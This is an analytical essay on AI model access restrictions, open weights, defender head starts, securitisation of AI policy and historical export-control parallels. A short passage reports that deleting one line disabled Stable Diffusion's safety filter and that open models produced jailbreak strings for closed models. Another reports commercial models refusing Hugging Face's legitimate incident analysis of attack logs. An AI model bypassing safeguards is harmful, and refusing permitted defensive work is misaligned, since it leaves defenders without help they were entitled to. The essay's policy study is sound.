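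The test's results varied by threat. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low in 2024, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for faked sexual images, because open models let people with little skill make images of a particular person, and they saw no good defence.

For their finding on software flaws, they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. The US order of June 2026 took two of those tools away. Former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos organised a protest letter whose signatories, like Anthropic, pointed to other models with the same problem. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), they also argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers. Fortune (2026) reported that many of them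 worked at companies such as Nvidia, Google and Sophos. These companies have both expertise and a commercial interest in access.

The test is weaker when developers apply it to one release at a time. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that small additions can add up to a large danger. If each of 20 releases made a successful attack 5% more likely than the release before, the likelihood would rise about 2.7-fold, even though no single release looked important. Shevlane and Dafoe had objected to this kind of reasoning in 2020, saying that researchers should ignore the argument that others would soon publish the same thing and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

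The right approach depends on what the decision-maker controls. A government acting alone cannot remove foreign models from circulation, so it should consider the additional effect of its own restriction. States negotiating a common limit can change what everyone releases, so they should consider the total effect.

Assessors often lack the comparison that either approach needs. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools. It adds that a comparison made on release day can become outdated because users may later weaken a model's safeguards through further training. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their test does not weigh the benefits of release or cover dangers nobody has thought of.

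### The case for caution with open weights

Developers cannot recall published weights, and much of the case for caution follows from this. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) report in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that deleting one line of code was enough to disable the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Open models can also help attackers find weaknesses in closed ones. Researchers used two open models to produce strings of characters that made models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic comply with harmful requests.

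Fixes also spread less well for models than for ordinary software, because people who misuse a model have reason to refuse an update that removes a capability, whereas computer owners want patches that keep intruders out. Seger and colleagues nevertheless thought that open release had done more good than harm up to 2023, but that some future models would be too dangerous to open, "at least initially". They recommended staged release and special access for researchers and auditors. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) raises the same concerns about recall and safeguards, and looks for options between fully open and fully closed models.

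The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped develop the race model in *Racing to the Precipice*, examined openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He expected it to do mostly good in the short term by spreading useful technology cheaply. He worried mainly about the final stage before superintelligence. If everyone has the same algorithms, the leading developers will be close together, and one that needs six months to make its system safe may have to give up the lead to do so.

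Bostrom also considered technologies that make destruction cheap and protection prohibitively expensive, such as an engineered microorganism. The danger then grows with the number of independent groups that have the technology. If each group has a 1% chance per year of releasing the organism, by accident or on purpose, the yearly risk is about 10% with ten groups and 63% with a hundred. For AI, Bostrom favoured openness about safety methods and goals, but was more doubtful about sharing source code, scientific findings and possibly capabilities.

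Much of the recent disagreement concerns what one country can achieve by closing its own models. Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* argues that ending American open-weight development probably wouldn't slow China and would send users to Chinese models. That essay is mainly about American influence. Commey (2026) addresses security in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, arguing that withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get a similar capability. A state agency or a rich criminal group may be able to steal the weights, distil the model or use a foreign one, while a small organisation defending itself often cannot. If capable attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, a restriction gives the attackers an advantage.

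Withholding a model from the public does not weaken a hostile state that already has an equivalent, and it may deprive defenders of a useful tool. The restriction can still be worthwhile because it keeps the capability from less skilled attackers, who have the fewest substitutes and would gain the most from release. In Commey's model, these attackers and irreversible harms are the main arguments for control. Publishing a model's weights may not help small defenders much, because they may lack the hardware to run it. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, but recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it.

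### Using a period of scarcity

If capable attackers will eventually find a substitute, a restriction mostly delays them. AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the interval between a capability's first demonstration and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer" (The Cognitive Revolution, *Helen Toner*). In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that using this time to prepare is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop the spread for good. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) add in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling the spread gets harder as more developers emerge, and also blocks beneficial uses.

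Defenders can also prepare faster if they get the capability first. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) calls this "differential access" and describes a scenario in which vetted security researchers and open-source developers get early access to an AI agent that finds software flaws. *The Oracle's Gambit* also favours releasing a model to defenders first over withholding it altogether. In its simulations, this was the developer's best choice in 80–95% of cases, but the inputs were estimates produced using language models, so the percentages are weak evidence about the real world.

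An early release protects people only if defenders finish their work in time. Commey gives a formula for the probability that a selected defender puts protection in place before attackers obtain a substitute and before the public release:

*P* = *μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

Here *τ* is the length of the head start in years, *μ* is the rate at which defenders finish, and *λ* is the rate at which attackers find substitutes. The average time each side needs is one divided by its rate. If defenders need about five months on average and attackers just over a year (*μ* = 2.5 and *λ* = 0.95), a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time. If defenders need two years and attackers three months (*μ* = 0.5 and *λ* = 4), it succeeds 11% of the time. Even an unlimited head start would barely raise that 11%, because attackers would find substitutes before defenders finished in eight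 cases out of nine. The rates are illustrative, and Commey notes that nobody has measured the real ones.

### An illustrative example: 1,000 software flaws

The formula describes one typical defender, but the number of defenders with access also matters. To see why, suppose that widely used software contains 1,000 flaws. Owners with access to a new model fix 15% of their remaining flaws each month, owners without access fix none, and attackers get a comparable model when the head start ends. These numbers are invented for illustration.

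If every owner has access, 377 of the 1,000 flaws remain after six months (0.85⁶, or about 38%). If the owners of only half the flawed software have access, they reduce their 500 flaws to 189, but the other 500 are untouched, so 689 remain.

| Head start | Flaws left if all owners have access | Flaws left if half have access |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 614 | 807 |
| 6 months | 377 | 689 |
| 12 months | 142 | 571 |

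The number of remaining flaws can never fall below 500 if half the owners are excluded, however long the head start lasts, but it falls to 689 in about ten weeks if all owners are included. Officials often have to choose between wide access and a long head start, because every additional user is another possible source of leaks. In this example, admitting all owners would leave fewer flaws even if the extra leaks cut the head start from six months to three.

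By the same arithmetic, if every owner writes patches at the same rate but half of users never install them, about 69% of the original exposure remains after six months.

Counting flaws can also overstate how much a head start protects, because an intruder may need only one. If a hospital's systems originally contained five of the flaws, chosen at random, the chance that at least one remains is about 91% after six months with full access and 54% after a year. A head start that ends with many flaws unrepaired may therefore do little for a large organisation with a lot of old software.

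### Restrictions drawn by nationality

Countries share software, so an official who accepts the second column of the table because the unprotected half belongs to other countries would also leave Americans exposed. An American hospital may run programs containing components that volunteers in Germany, India and China maintain. Suppose that the half with access consists of American owners, and that every hospital in the world uses both halves of the software. American hospitals are then left with 689 flaws per thousand, the same as everyone else, compared with 377 if they used only American software.

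Nationality is therefore a poor guide to who should get a defensive tool. It matters more whose code people depend on, and a restriction based on nationality can exclude the one person able to repair a widely used component. Such a restriction is also hard to apply. Khawam explains that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time when the June order arrived, so American defenders lost access to the models along with foreigners.

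A partial exclusion has already had uneven effects. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk 2026) found that large American firms with early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model more than doubled their disclosures of software flaws relative to excluded Chinese and Russian firms. The American firms could also use the model on open-source software, which helps foreigners who use the same code. They fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, though Mosk could not observe whether users installed the patches.

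Governments may have a reason to accept the gap, because intelligence services break into foreign systems through unrepaired flaws. A state might therefore prefer that flaws in its rival's software stay unrepaired. That could serve national security where the rival uses separate software, as some armed forces do. But if both states use the same software, the flaw also leaves the state's own hospitals exposed to criminals.

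### When closure does not protect defenders

A head start doesn't help defenders if nobody can make a fix. A centrifuge design, for example, is withheld so that others never get it, and delaying them by a few months achieves little unless something else changes in the meantime. Permanent denial requires much stronger controls. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, nuclear non-proliferation took inspections, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it was enforceable partly because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium. Copies of a model's weights have no comparable physical bottleneck, although the chips needed to train and run large models provide a partial one.

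Keeping a model closed also achieves little if the capability lag is shorter than the time defenders need. Britain's AI Security Institute, whose estimate Commey cites, found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In the illustrative example with full access, 522 flaws would remain after four months and 321 after seven. Attackers may take longer than the lag to put a new model to use, but they may also have obtained a closed model sooner.

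The argument fails most clearly when the restriction blocks the defenders themselves, which can happen without any government order. After AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, its staff tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. The models refused because the requests contained real attack code, so the staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model they ran themselves. Hugging Face still recommended keeping safeguards on commercial models, with a vetted alternative ready for emergencies.

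Exclusion can also weaken future defences. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported fears that the June order would discourage American companies from building tools to find and repair flaws. If companies expect to lose their best defensive products once they become powerful, they have less reason to develop them, and defenders who get a head start later will have weaker tools to use.

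## Official texts: what changes when AI is called a security threat

The public usually learns of an AI restriction through an official text, such as an order, a letter or a press release. Many of these texts call AI a threat to national security. The label matters because, when officials face a threat, people accept secrecy and haste that they would not accept in ordinary regulation.

The political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out a theory of this process, called securitisation, in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Securitisation begins when a speaker with authority says that something people value will not survive unless the government takes measures outside ordinary politics. It succeeds only if an audience, such as a parliament or the voters, accepts that claim. The danger does not have to be real. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*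 (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) stresses that successful securitisation shows only that the speaker was persuasive.

### Testing a document

Researchers test a document for securitisation by identifying the speaker, what is said to be in danger, the audience and the exceptional measure. In the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, the speaker was Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He referred to technologies "essential to the national security of the United States", so he presented the American state as the thing in danger. The exceptional measure was the ban on foreign users, and to impose it he departed from his department's earlier reading of export-control law.

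The audience is harder to identify. Lutnick wrote to a company that had to obey, and he did not need a vote in Congress first. On a strict reading of the theory, the letter was an exceptional measure that no audience had approved.

In E-International Relations' *Interview*, the security scholar Rita Floyd distinguishes rhetorical securitisation, in which an audience accepts the claim that something is a threat, from full securitisation, in which someone also changes their behaviour. Many speeches about an AI race achieve rhetorical securitisation at most. The June letter changed behaviour, since it led Anthropic to switch off both models.

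### Threats, risks and words with several meanings

To study larger collections of texts, researchers label passages by theme and count the labels. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells applied 30 labels to 25 American texts from government bodies, technical experts and the press. They distinguished threat language, used to name an enemy and demand urgent action, from risk language, used to describe conditions that could lead to harm and call for precautions.

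President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mostly used the language of risk. "Regulation" made up 20.3% of its labels and "militarization" 1.6%. In a report by the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the president and Congress, "regulation" made up 3.3% and "militarization" 10.7%. The commission mentioned China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that an institution's mandate shapes its language. They also considered whether the party in power made a difference, but had too few texts to tell.

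Such counts partly reflect a document's subject. The highest share reported for "militarization", 43.7%, comes from a Congressional Research Service report titled *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*.

Most of the scientists and technical experts in the collection described a danger to humanity as a whole. Scholars call this macrosecuritisation. It can conflict with national securitisation, but a state acting for its own sake may also protect others. If a government requires developers to stop their AI from helping with biological weapons, people in other countries are safer too. If it mainly wants to beat a rival, it is more likely to militarise the technology and take less care. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the effect depends less on whom a text promises to protect than on how it frames the threat and which measures follow.

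The same word can also mean different things to different governments. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, measured which words appear near "safety" in European Union, American and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025. "Safety" was most closely associated with "health" in the EU texts, as in rules for medical devices, and with "robustness" and "reliability" in the American texts. The Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was most closely associated with "stability". Guo and Zhang argue that the three governments are regulating different things under one name, so an international agreement on "AI safety" may hide disagreement about what it covers.

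The evidence is much stronger for the EU than for the United States. Guo and Zhang moved a 15-word window through the texts, so a word used once falls into 15 overlapping windows. "Health" appears in 975 windows and "stability" in 135. "Robustness", the main American association, appears in only 15, so it seems to depend on a single use of the word.

### Security as an argument against rules

The language of security can also help companies resist regulation. The legal scholar Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, examined what four companies told the US government when it asked for advice on its AI Action Plan:

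- OpenAI warned that state laws could undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government.
- Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models, partly to keep the focus on national security.
- Anthropic asked the government to remove regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid deployment.
- Amazon said that policies favouring "technological dynamism and open markets" best served national security.

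Abiri calls the thinking behind such requests the "Regulation Sacrifice", the view that every month of extra speed matters more to national security than any danger oversight could prevent. Abiri sees a similar pattern in China, where the final generative AI rules of July 2023 dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement but kept security assessments and strict content controls.

The submissions are good evidence of what the companies wanted and how they argued for it. They are weaker evidence of a general campaign against oversight, since Anthropic and OpenAI also asked the government to develop its own ability to assess powerful models. Abiri adds that the argument survives because it serves powerful interests. That is plausible, because lighter rules save companies money, but a company that sincerely feared a Chinese lead could have sent the same submission. Abiri acknowledges that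 scholars have to infer Beijing's intentions from public statements and successive drafts, because officials there deliberate in private.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, make the more technical argument that talk of an arms race lowers the safety standard that AI systems have to meet. They start with the work of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped found technological risk analysis. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. In established safety engineering, society first decides how much risk it will tolerate. Engineers then write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a particular system meets the limit in a particular use.

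AI companies have borrowed the term without setting such limits. Khlaaf and Myers West examined several company frameworks, including Google DeepMind's, and found promises to avoid a "large-scale catastrophe" that was neither defined nor quantified. They believe the supposed race with China makes officials willing to accept this. As an example, they cite a Pentagon task force that assessed models by their general capabilities, although military standards call for testing a system in its intended use.

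The argument is strongest for systems with a known and deadly use, such as helping to choose targets. It applies less well to the misuse of a general-purpose model, because nobody can write a safety case for every possible use or tell from a failure rate whether the model would help someone build a weapon. The texts also do not establish that any armed force bought a less safe system because of the rivalry.

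### The institutes change their names

Britain and the United States both removed the word "safety" from the names of their AI testing bodies in 2025. British Technology Secretary Peter Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference in February that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the renamed institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office and work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

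Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Kyle used the language of security but did not ask for exceptional powers, so the announcement was not securitisation in the full sense. In its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute, the research group where Khlaaf and Myers West work, took the defence partnership as a worrying sign that the government was turning towards military uses of AI, which bring their own security weaknesses. The AI Security Institute now describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, without mentioning national security.

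In June 2025 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* assigned the centre to test models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and to look for hidden weaknesses in foreign ones. The centre was also to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. A year later a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

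The centre's openness probably matters more to other countries than its name. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader, that its staff answered to the White House and that it had stopped publishing its research. Some work still reaches the public through partners. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a test of the dangers that models pose in chemistry, which the company Scale AI published in October. But foreign hospitals and governments get no warning if the centre finds a dangerous ability and tells only the White House.

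### One appeal, two opposite policies

When Lutnick announced the new centre, he complained that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". A year later, he cited national security to cut foreigners off from two models. The government was now limiting who could have access to AI for the same reason that companies and officials had given for opposing rules on its development.

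The two positions are consistent if the aim is to protect an American lead, since rules on development might slow American companies and foreign access might help rivals catch up. They are harder to reconcile if the aim is to protect everyone from dangerous models, because a model can be stolen, or fail while its developer is running it, before any foreign customer uses it. So when a government cites a danger to everyone, it matters whether it also restrains its own developers. In Executive Order 14409, the US government asks them only for voluntary cooperation.

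But Lutnick may have changed his mind. Between the two statements, AI became much better at finding software flaws, so he could have seen little need for caution in 2025 and been sincerely alarmed in 2026. His words fit either explanation. To establish his motive, researchers would need records of private discussions, testimony under oath or a long series of decisions to compare.

Official texts contain even less information about results. Lutnick's letter records a fear that foreign military intelligence might use the models, but it is not evidence that anyone was doing so or that the order stopped an attack.

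Vague terms make such reversals easier. Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that without a settled definition of "AI weaponization", officials can renegotiate limits based on computing power whenever domestic priorities change. Security policy then becomes a dispute about industrial competitiveness. Gupta and Reddie propose a definition based on intent and capability, with regularly updated tests of the abilities that matter for weapons. Outsiders could then check whether a model was as dangerous as officials claimed.

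Hurel's commentary for RUSI describes three problems that may arise when governments treat access to AI models as a matter of national security. She expects fragmentation, because companies and governments set their own levels of access, and some security researchers already do not know what kind of access they have. She also expects exclusion, because countries other than the United States have little say in who gets a model. Finally, she is concerned about capture, because without a common standard each company has to negotiate with Washington alone, and the government can put pressure on what the company sells.

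Hurel contrasts this with EU law, which also lets officials demand access to models but sets out their powers in its published text. The American threshold is classified, so a company or an allied government cannot easily challenge it. Hurel was writing in June, the same month as the order, so much of what she says about exclusion and capture is a forecast.

### When an appeal to security is justified

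Hurel accepts that frontier models matter to national security, and critics of securitisation need to explain how to handle real dangers. An engineered virus would kill people whether or not a minister had called it a threat. Floyd argues that the founders of securitisation theory generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics, which is impractical when a threat is real.

In *Symposium introduction*, Floyd adapts just war theory to decide when exceptional measures are morally permissible. She sets five conditions for starting such measures, which can be turned into questions about an AI restriction.

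| Floyd's condition | Question for an AI restriction |
|---|---|
| Just reason | Is there a real threat to the survival or basic character of a society, or to people's lives? |
| Just referent | Does the state being protected meet its people's basic needs and respect those of outsiders? |
| Right intention | Do officials sincerely want to counter the threat they named? |
| Proportionality | Does the expected protection against that threat outweigh the expected harm? |
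| Chance of success | Is the restriction more likely to work than a less harmful alternative? |

Once measures are in force, officials must keep them aimed at the threat, cause as little harm as possible and respect certain human rights. When the threat has passed, they must end the measures, ideally with a public announcement.

Two of these conditions are especially demanding for AI restrictions. A model that helped a small group make a pandemic virus could meet the first, because it could threaten a society's survival. A model that helped criminals extort money from hospitals would be a serious danger but would rarely threaten a society's survival, so the proper response would be ordinary criminal law and regulation. Under the proportionality condition, officials may count only protection against the threat they named. If the US government justifies an order by the danger of cyber attacks,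 it cannot also count the commercial value of keeping American technology out of foreign hands.

The condition about outsiders deals with the conflict between national and global security. A government may put its own people first, but it cannot justify exceptional measures to defend a political order that disregards the basic needs of everyone else.

Securitisation that meets all five conditions is permissible but not obligatory. In a later chapter, *When is securitization morally required*, Floyd argues that it becomes a duty only as a last resort, when less harmful alternatives will not work. A government could therefore also be at fault for relying on ordinary politics while a preventable catastrophe approached.

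The criminologist Ian Loader, replying to Floyd in the same symposium, doubts that officials would apply such a list, because they often deny that they are securitising anything and act in moments of anxiety, when there is little time for moral argument. Floyd accepts that perhaps no real case has met her conditions. With AI, citizens also cannot judge whether a threat is real if the evidence is classified. Legislators or judges with security clearance could examine the evidence for them, but foreigners affected by the restriction would still have to take the government's word.

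Many AI rules do not need an exception to normal politics. Biden's 2023 order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells regard this reporting requirement as normal politics, since regulators of medicines and aircraft make similar demands without declaring an emergency.

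## History: nuclear secrecy, encryption and satellite controls

The United States has cited national security to restrict nuclear knowledge, encryption and commercial satellites. Official texts record what the government feared, but the results of a restriction can take decades to appear. Enough time has passed in these three cases to see how US allies and rivals responded.

### Nuclear secrecy and Britain's bomb

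In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, wrote a paper on whether a uranium bomb was feasible. Britain shared its early research with the United States, and British scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs.

Congress ended this exchange in 1946. According to the online course provider FutureLearn, the United States mistrusted Britain because it feared Britain would build its own bomb and doubted that British security could keep nuclear secrets from Soviet spies.

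The Atomic Energy Act, also called the McMahon Act after the senator who introduced it, began as a milder bill. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* recounts that it first offered some international exchange of scientific information. By the time President Truman signed it in August 1946, it allowed the death penalty for passing on "restricted data", a term that covered civilian as well as military information. Such information was "born secret", meaning that the restriction applied from the moment anyone produced it until the new Atomic Energy Commission lifted it.

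Britain regarded the Act as a betrayal and went ahead alone. The NDA Archives' *1940s* lists the sites Britain built to make material for a bomb, including Harwell, Windscale and Springfields. According to Atomic Archive's *Britain Goes Nuclear*, Britain tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952 and its first hydrogen bomb in November 1957. When Congress amended the Act in 1958 and cooperation resumed, Britain had already built its own nuclear weapons, which the Americans had feared it would do.

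The Act may not have caused Britain to build a bomb. Britain founded its research establishment at Harwell at the start of 1946, months before Truman signed the Act, and would probably have had a weapons programme anyway. Its scientists also returned from America with knowledge that the Act could not take away. The Nuclear Museum's *British Nuclear Program* (2017) calls the British bomb both an offshoot of the American programme and an independent project. The Act may have affected how much of the work Britain had to repeat more than whether it built a bomb.

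The Act came too late to keep details of the plutonium bomb from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at the Los Alamos laboratory, had already given them to Soviet intelligence, and the Soviet Union tested its own plutonium bomb in August 1949. American doubts about British security therefore had some basis, although Fuchs did his most damaging spying inside an American laboratory.

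Of the five effects of restriction, this case gives the strongest evidence of lost cooperation, which lasted twelve years. It also gives some evidence of rival reaction, although the state that reacted, Britain, was an ally. The harm to the United States was modest because Britain stayed on its side, but the world had one more nuclear arsenal where an accident or theft could happen.

*Donald Trump's blocking of Anthropic is capricious and chaotic* (2026), an article from The Economist, compares the 1946 Act with the order that cut allies off from two AI models in June 2026. But few allies could now build their own replacement, as Britain did. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that two countries control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, and that the cost of staying at the leading edge grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. They think most states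 could run and govern AI systems on their own soil but could not train frontier models at the leaders' pace. Britain had no other country's technology to adopt in 1946, but an excluded ally today can adopt another country's open-weight model, and is more likely to do so than to start a new national programme.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the 1946 Act's born-secret rule as a precedent for restricting research that would bring superintelligence closer. But Congress found the original rule too strict even for nuclear research. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) notes that a new Act in 1954 let scientists share nuclear research with industry to promote civilian nuclear power. There was no nuclear power industry to object in 1946, whereas private companies already do most frontier AI research and sell the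 results.

### From the Baruch plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

While Congress was restricting access to American nuclear knowledge, the Truman administration was offering to give up its monopoly on nuclear weapons. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946 proposed an international body that would control the raw materials for nuclear fission and carry out all dangerous nuclear work. In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a modified version to the United Nations. His version added penalties that no country could veto and let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed.

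Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that researchers mostly treat the Baruch Plan as a warning. One group concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Another also blames its failure on the emerging Cold War, worries about sovereignty, American domestic politics and excessive secrecy. Seven weeks after Baruch's speech, while Moscow was still considering the offer of shared control, Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which forbade American scientists to share nuclear information.

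A more limited bargain, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, succeeded two decades later. Five states kept their nuclear weapons and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members agreed not to acquire any and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. According to one study in Hatz's review, the treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more states from getting nuclear weapons.

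In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. By 2025 nine had them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was only part of the reason, since many countries also relied on a superpower's protection or decided that a bomb was not worth having. The treaty also did not stop every determined state. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea left before testing its first bomb.

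It is hard to say how much secrecy contributed. Before the war, the physicist Leó Szilárd urged colleagues to keep their fission research quiet, but this had limited or ambiguous success, according to one of the studies Hatz reviewed. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after Hiroshima, Britain seven, France fifteen and China nineteen. Secrecy probably lengthened some of these delays, but a state that knew how a bomb worked still needed uranium or plutonium in a form that few factories could produce. Controls on those materials could keep working after the scientific ideas had spread.

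The treaty is therefore the best historical support for denial. It combined control of a scarce material with inspections, and it gave excluded countries something in return.

AI has no point of control as good as fissile material, because models spread easily once their weights are out, as *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) notes. Inspectors can weigh plutonium and compare the result with a country's records, but copying a file of model weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory shows nothing missing. Advanced chips are the nearest substitute for uranium, but one of the works in Hatz's review notes that they are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

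### Encryption and the weak keys that stayed behind

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. From the 1970s to the 1990s, the US government restricted its export, largely because strong encryption abroad would make it harder for intelligence agencies to read foreign communications. Officials classed it as a munition. According to Foreign Policy In Focus, this led to a federal investigation of Phil Zimmermann, who had written a program for encrypting email.

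Companies could still export weak encryption. According to DigiCert's *FREAK*, the rules limited keys for RSA, a widely used encryption method, to 512 bits in exported web software. An RSA key contains a large number made by multiplying two primes, and anyone who can factor it back into those primes can break the encryption. The limit suited an intelligence agency as long as it had far more computing power than anyone else. That advantage did not last, and in 1999 researchers publicly factored a 512-bit number.

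The restriction was also hard to enforce because the mathematics was public, so foreign programmers could write strong encryption themselves. American companies and civil-liberties groups campaigned against the rules. The government promoted the Clipper chip, which would have let officials read encrypted traffic, but few adopted it. In 1996 the Clinton administration moved most commercial encryption from the munitions rules to the Commerce Department's lighter controls, and by 2000 browsers could use stronger keys.

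The weak keys stayed in use, however. Software makers had built an "export-grade" mode into web programs so that they could communicate with products sold abroad, and many engineers never removed it. In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw called FREAK. Because of bugs in several major browsers, an attacker who intercepted a connection could force it into export-grade mode, even if both sides supported strong encryption. Two months later another team announced Logjam, a similar attack on a different method of agreeing keys. Logjam came from a flaw in the design of TLS, the standard protocol for secure web connections, so it affected every modern browser.

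Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet to measure how many servers still accepted the weak keys behind FREAK. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) reports the same kind of measurement for Logjam.

| Flaw | Servers scanned | Share initially vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| FREAK | Secure web servers with certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% |
| FREAK | All secure web servers | 26.3% |
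| FREAK | Secure servers at the million most popular domains | 9.6% |
| Logjam | Mail servers with encrypted connections | 14.8% |
| Logjam | Secure servers at the million most popular domains | 8.4% |
| Logjam | Secure websites that browsers trust | 3.4% |

The export rules on encryption were meant to make foreigners' messages easier to read, but they left Americans and their rivals with the same weakness. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reports that researchers spent about $100 to break the weak key of the public website of the National Security Agency, America's code-breaking service, though this gave them no access to the agency's internal network. A week after the attack was announced, popular sites that still accepted export-grade keys included those of the US Senate and a large Chinese state bank.

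The percentages count servers that were open to attack, and nobody knows how many people were attacked. An attacker also needed a vulnerable browser and a position on the network between the browser and the server. After the researchers went public, the vulnerable share of web servers with trusted certificates soon fell from 36.7% to 6.5%. The engineers who kept an obsolete option for 15 years are partly to blame. The government has never published what its agencies learned from weakly encrypted messages in the 1990s, so outsiders cannot weigh that gain against the later harm.

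The case is evidence of displacement, since foreign programmers could supply what American companies could not sell. Denial worked only against people who used the weakened products and whose adversaries had enough computing power to break the encryption. But the restriction also introduced a defect into shared software, and the resulting damage, which came to light in 2015, does not fit any of the five effects.

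Cutting foreigners off from an AI model does not introduce such a defect. A closer parallel would be a rule that let companies export only models that write less secure code. Foreign programmers would use those models, and some of their faulty code would end up in software Americans also run.

AI is also harder for outsiders to reproduce than encryption. A competent programmer could write an encryption program from a textbook, but training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of money. A developer that keeps its weights secret can therefore withhold more than an encryption company could, but this difference largely disappears once it publishes them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that open weights resemble encryption more than centrifuges, and that governments should concentrate on hardware instead. The Economist article argues that strong encryption became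 widely available abroad, whereas the United States still has a clear lead in AI. Britain's AI Security Institute, however, put the leading open-weight models only months behind.

In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that coordinate their export controls, added software for breaking into computers to its lists. According to Foreign Policy In Focus, the definition was so vague that it also covered legitimate tools for testing a system's defences. Officials would face the same difficulty defining an AI model that is good at finding software flaws.

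### Satellites and the disputed cost of strict controls

The satellite case began when two Chinese rocket launches carrying American-made satellites failed in 1995 and 1996. The manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, helped investigate the failures, and members of Congress feared that their advice had helped China improve its ballistic missiles. *Export Controls* (1999), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, also records this concern. The government later fined both companies heavily.

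Congress responded by ordering commercial satellites back onto the US Munitions List. The change took effect on 15 March 1999, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000). From then on, a satellite for television broadcasts came under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the rules for exporting weapons. The new law poorly matched the original problem. Hoffner (2020) explains in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* that the violations mainly concerned information about the rockets, which the satellite export licences had never covered.

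Foreign companies saw a chance to win business. In 2002 the French manufacturer Alcatel began to market an "ITAR-free" satellite, which supposedly contained no American parts that would require a licence. The satellite appealed especially to customers who wanted a cheap launch on a Chinese rocket.

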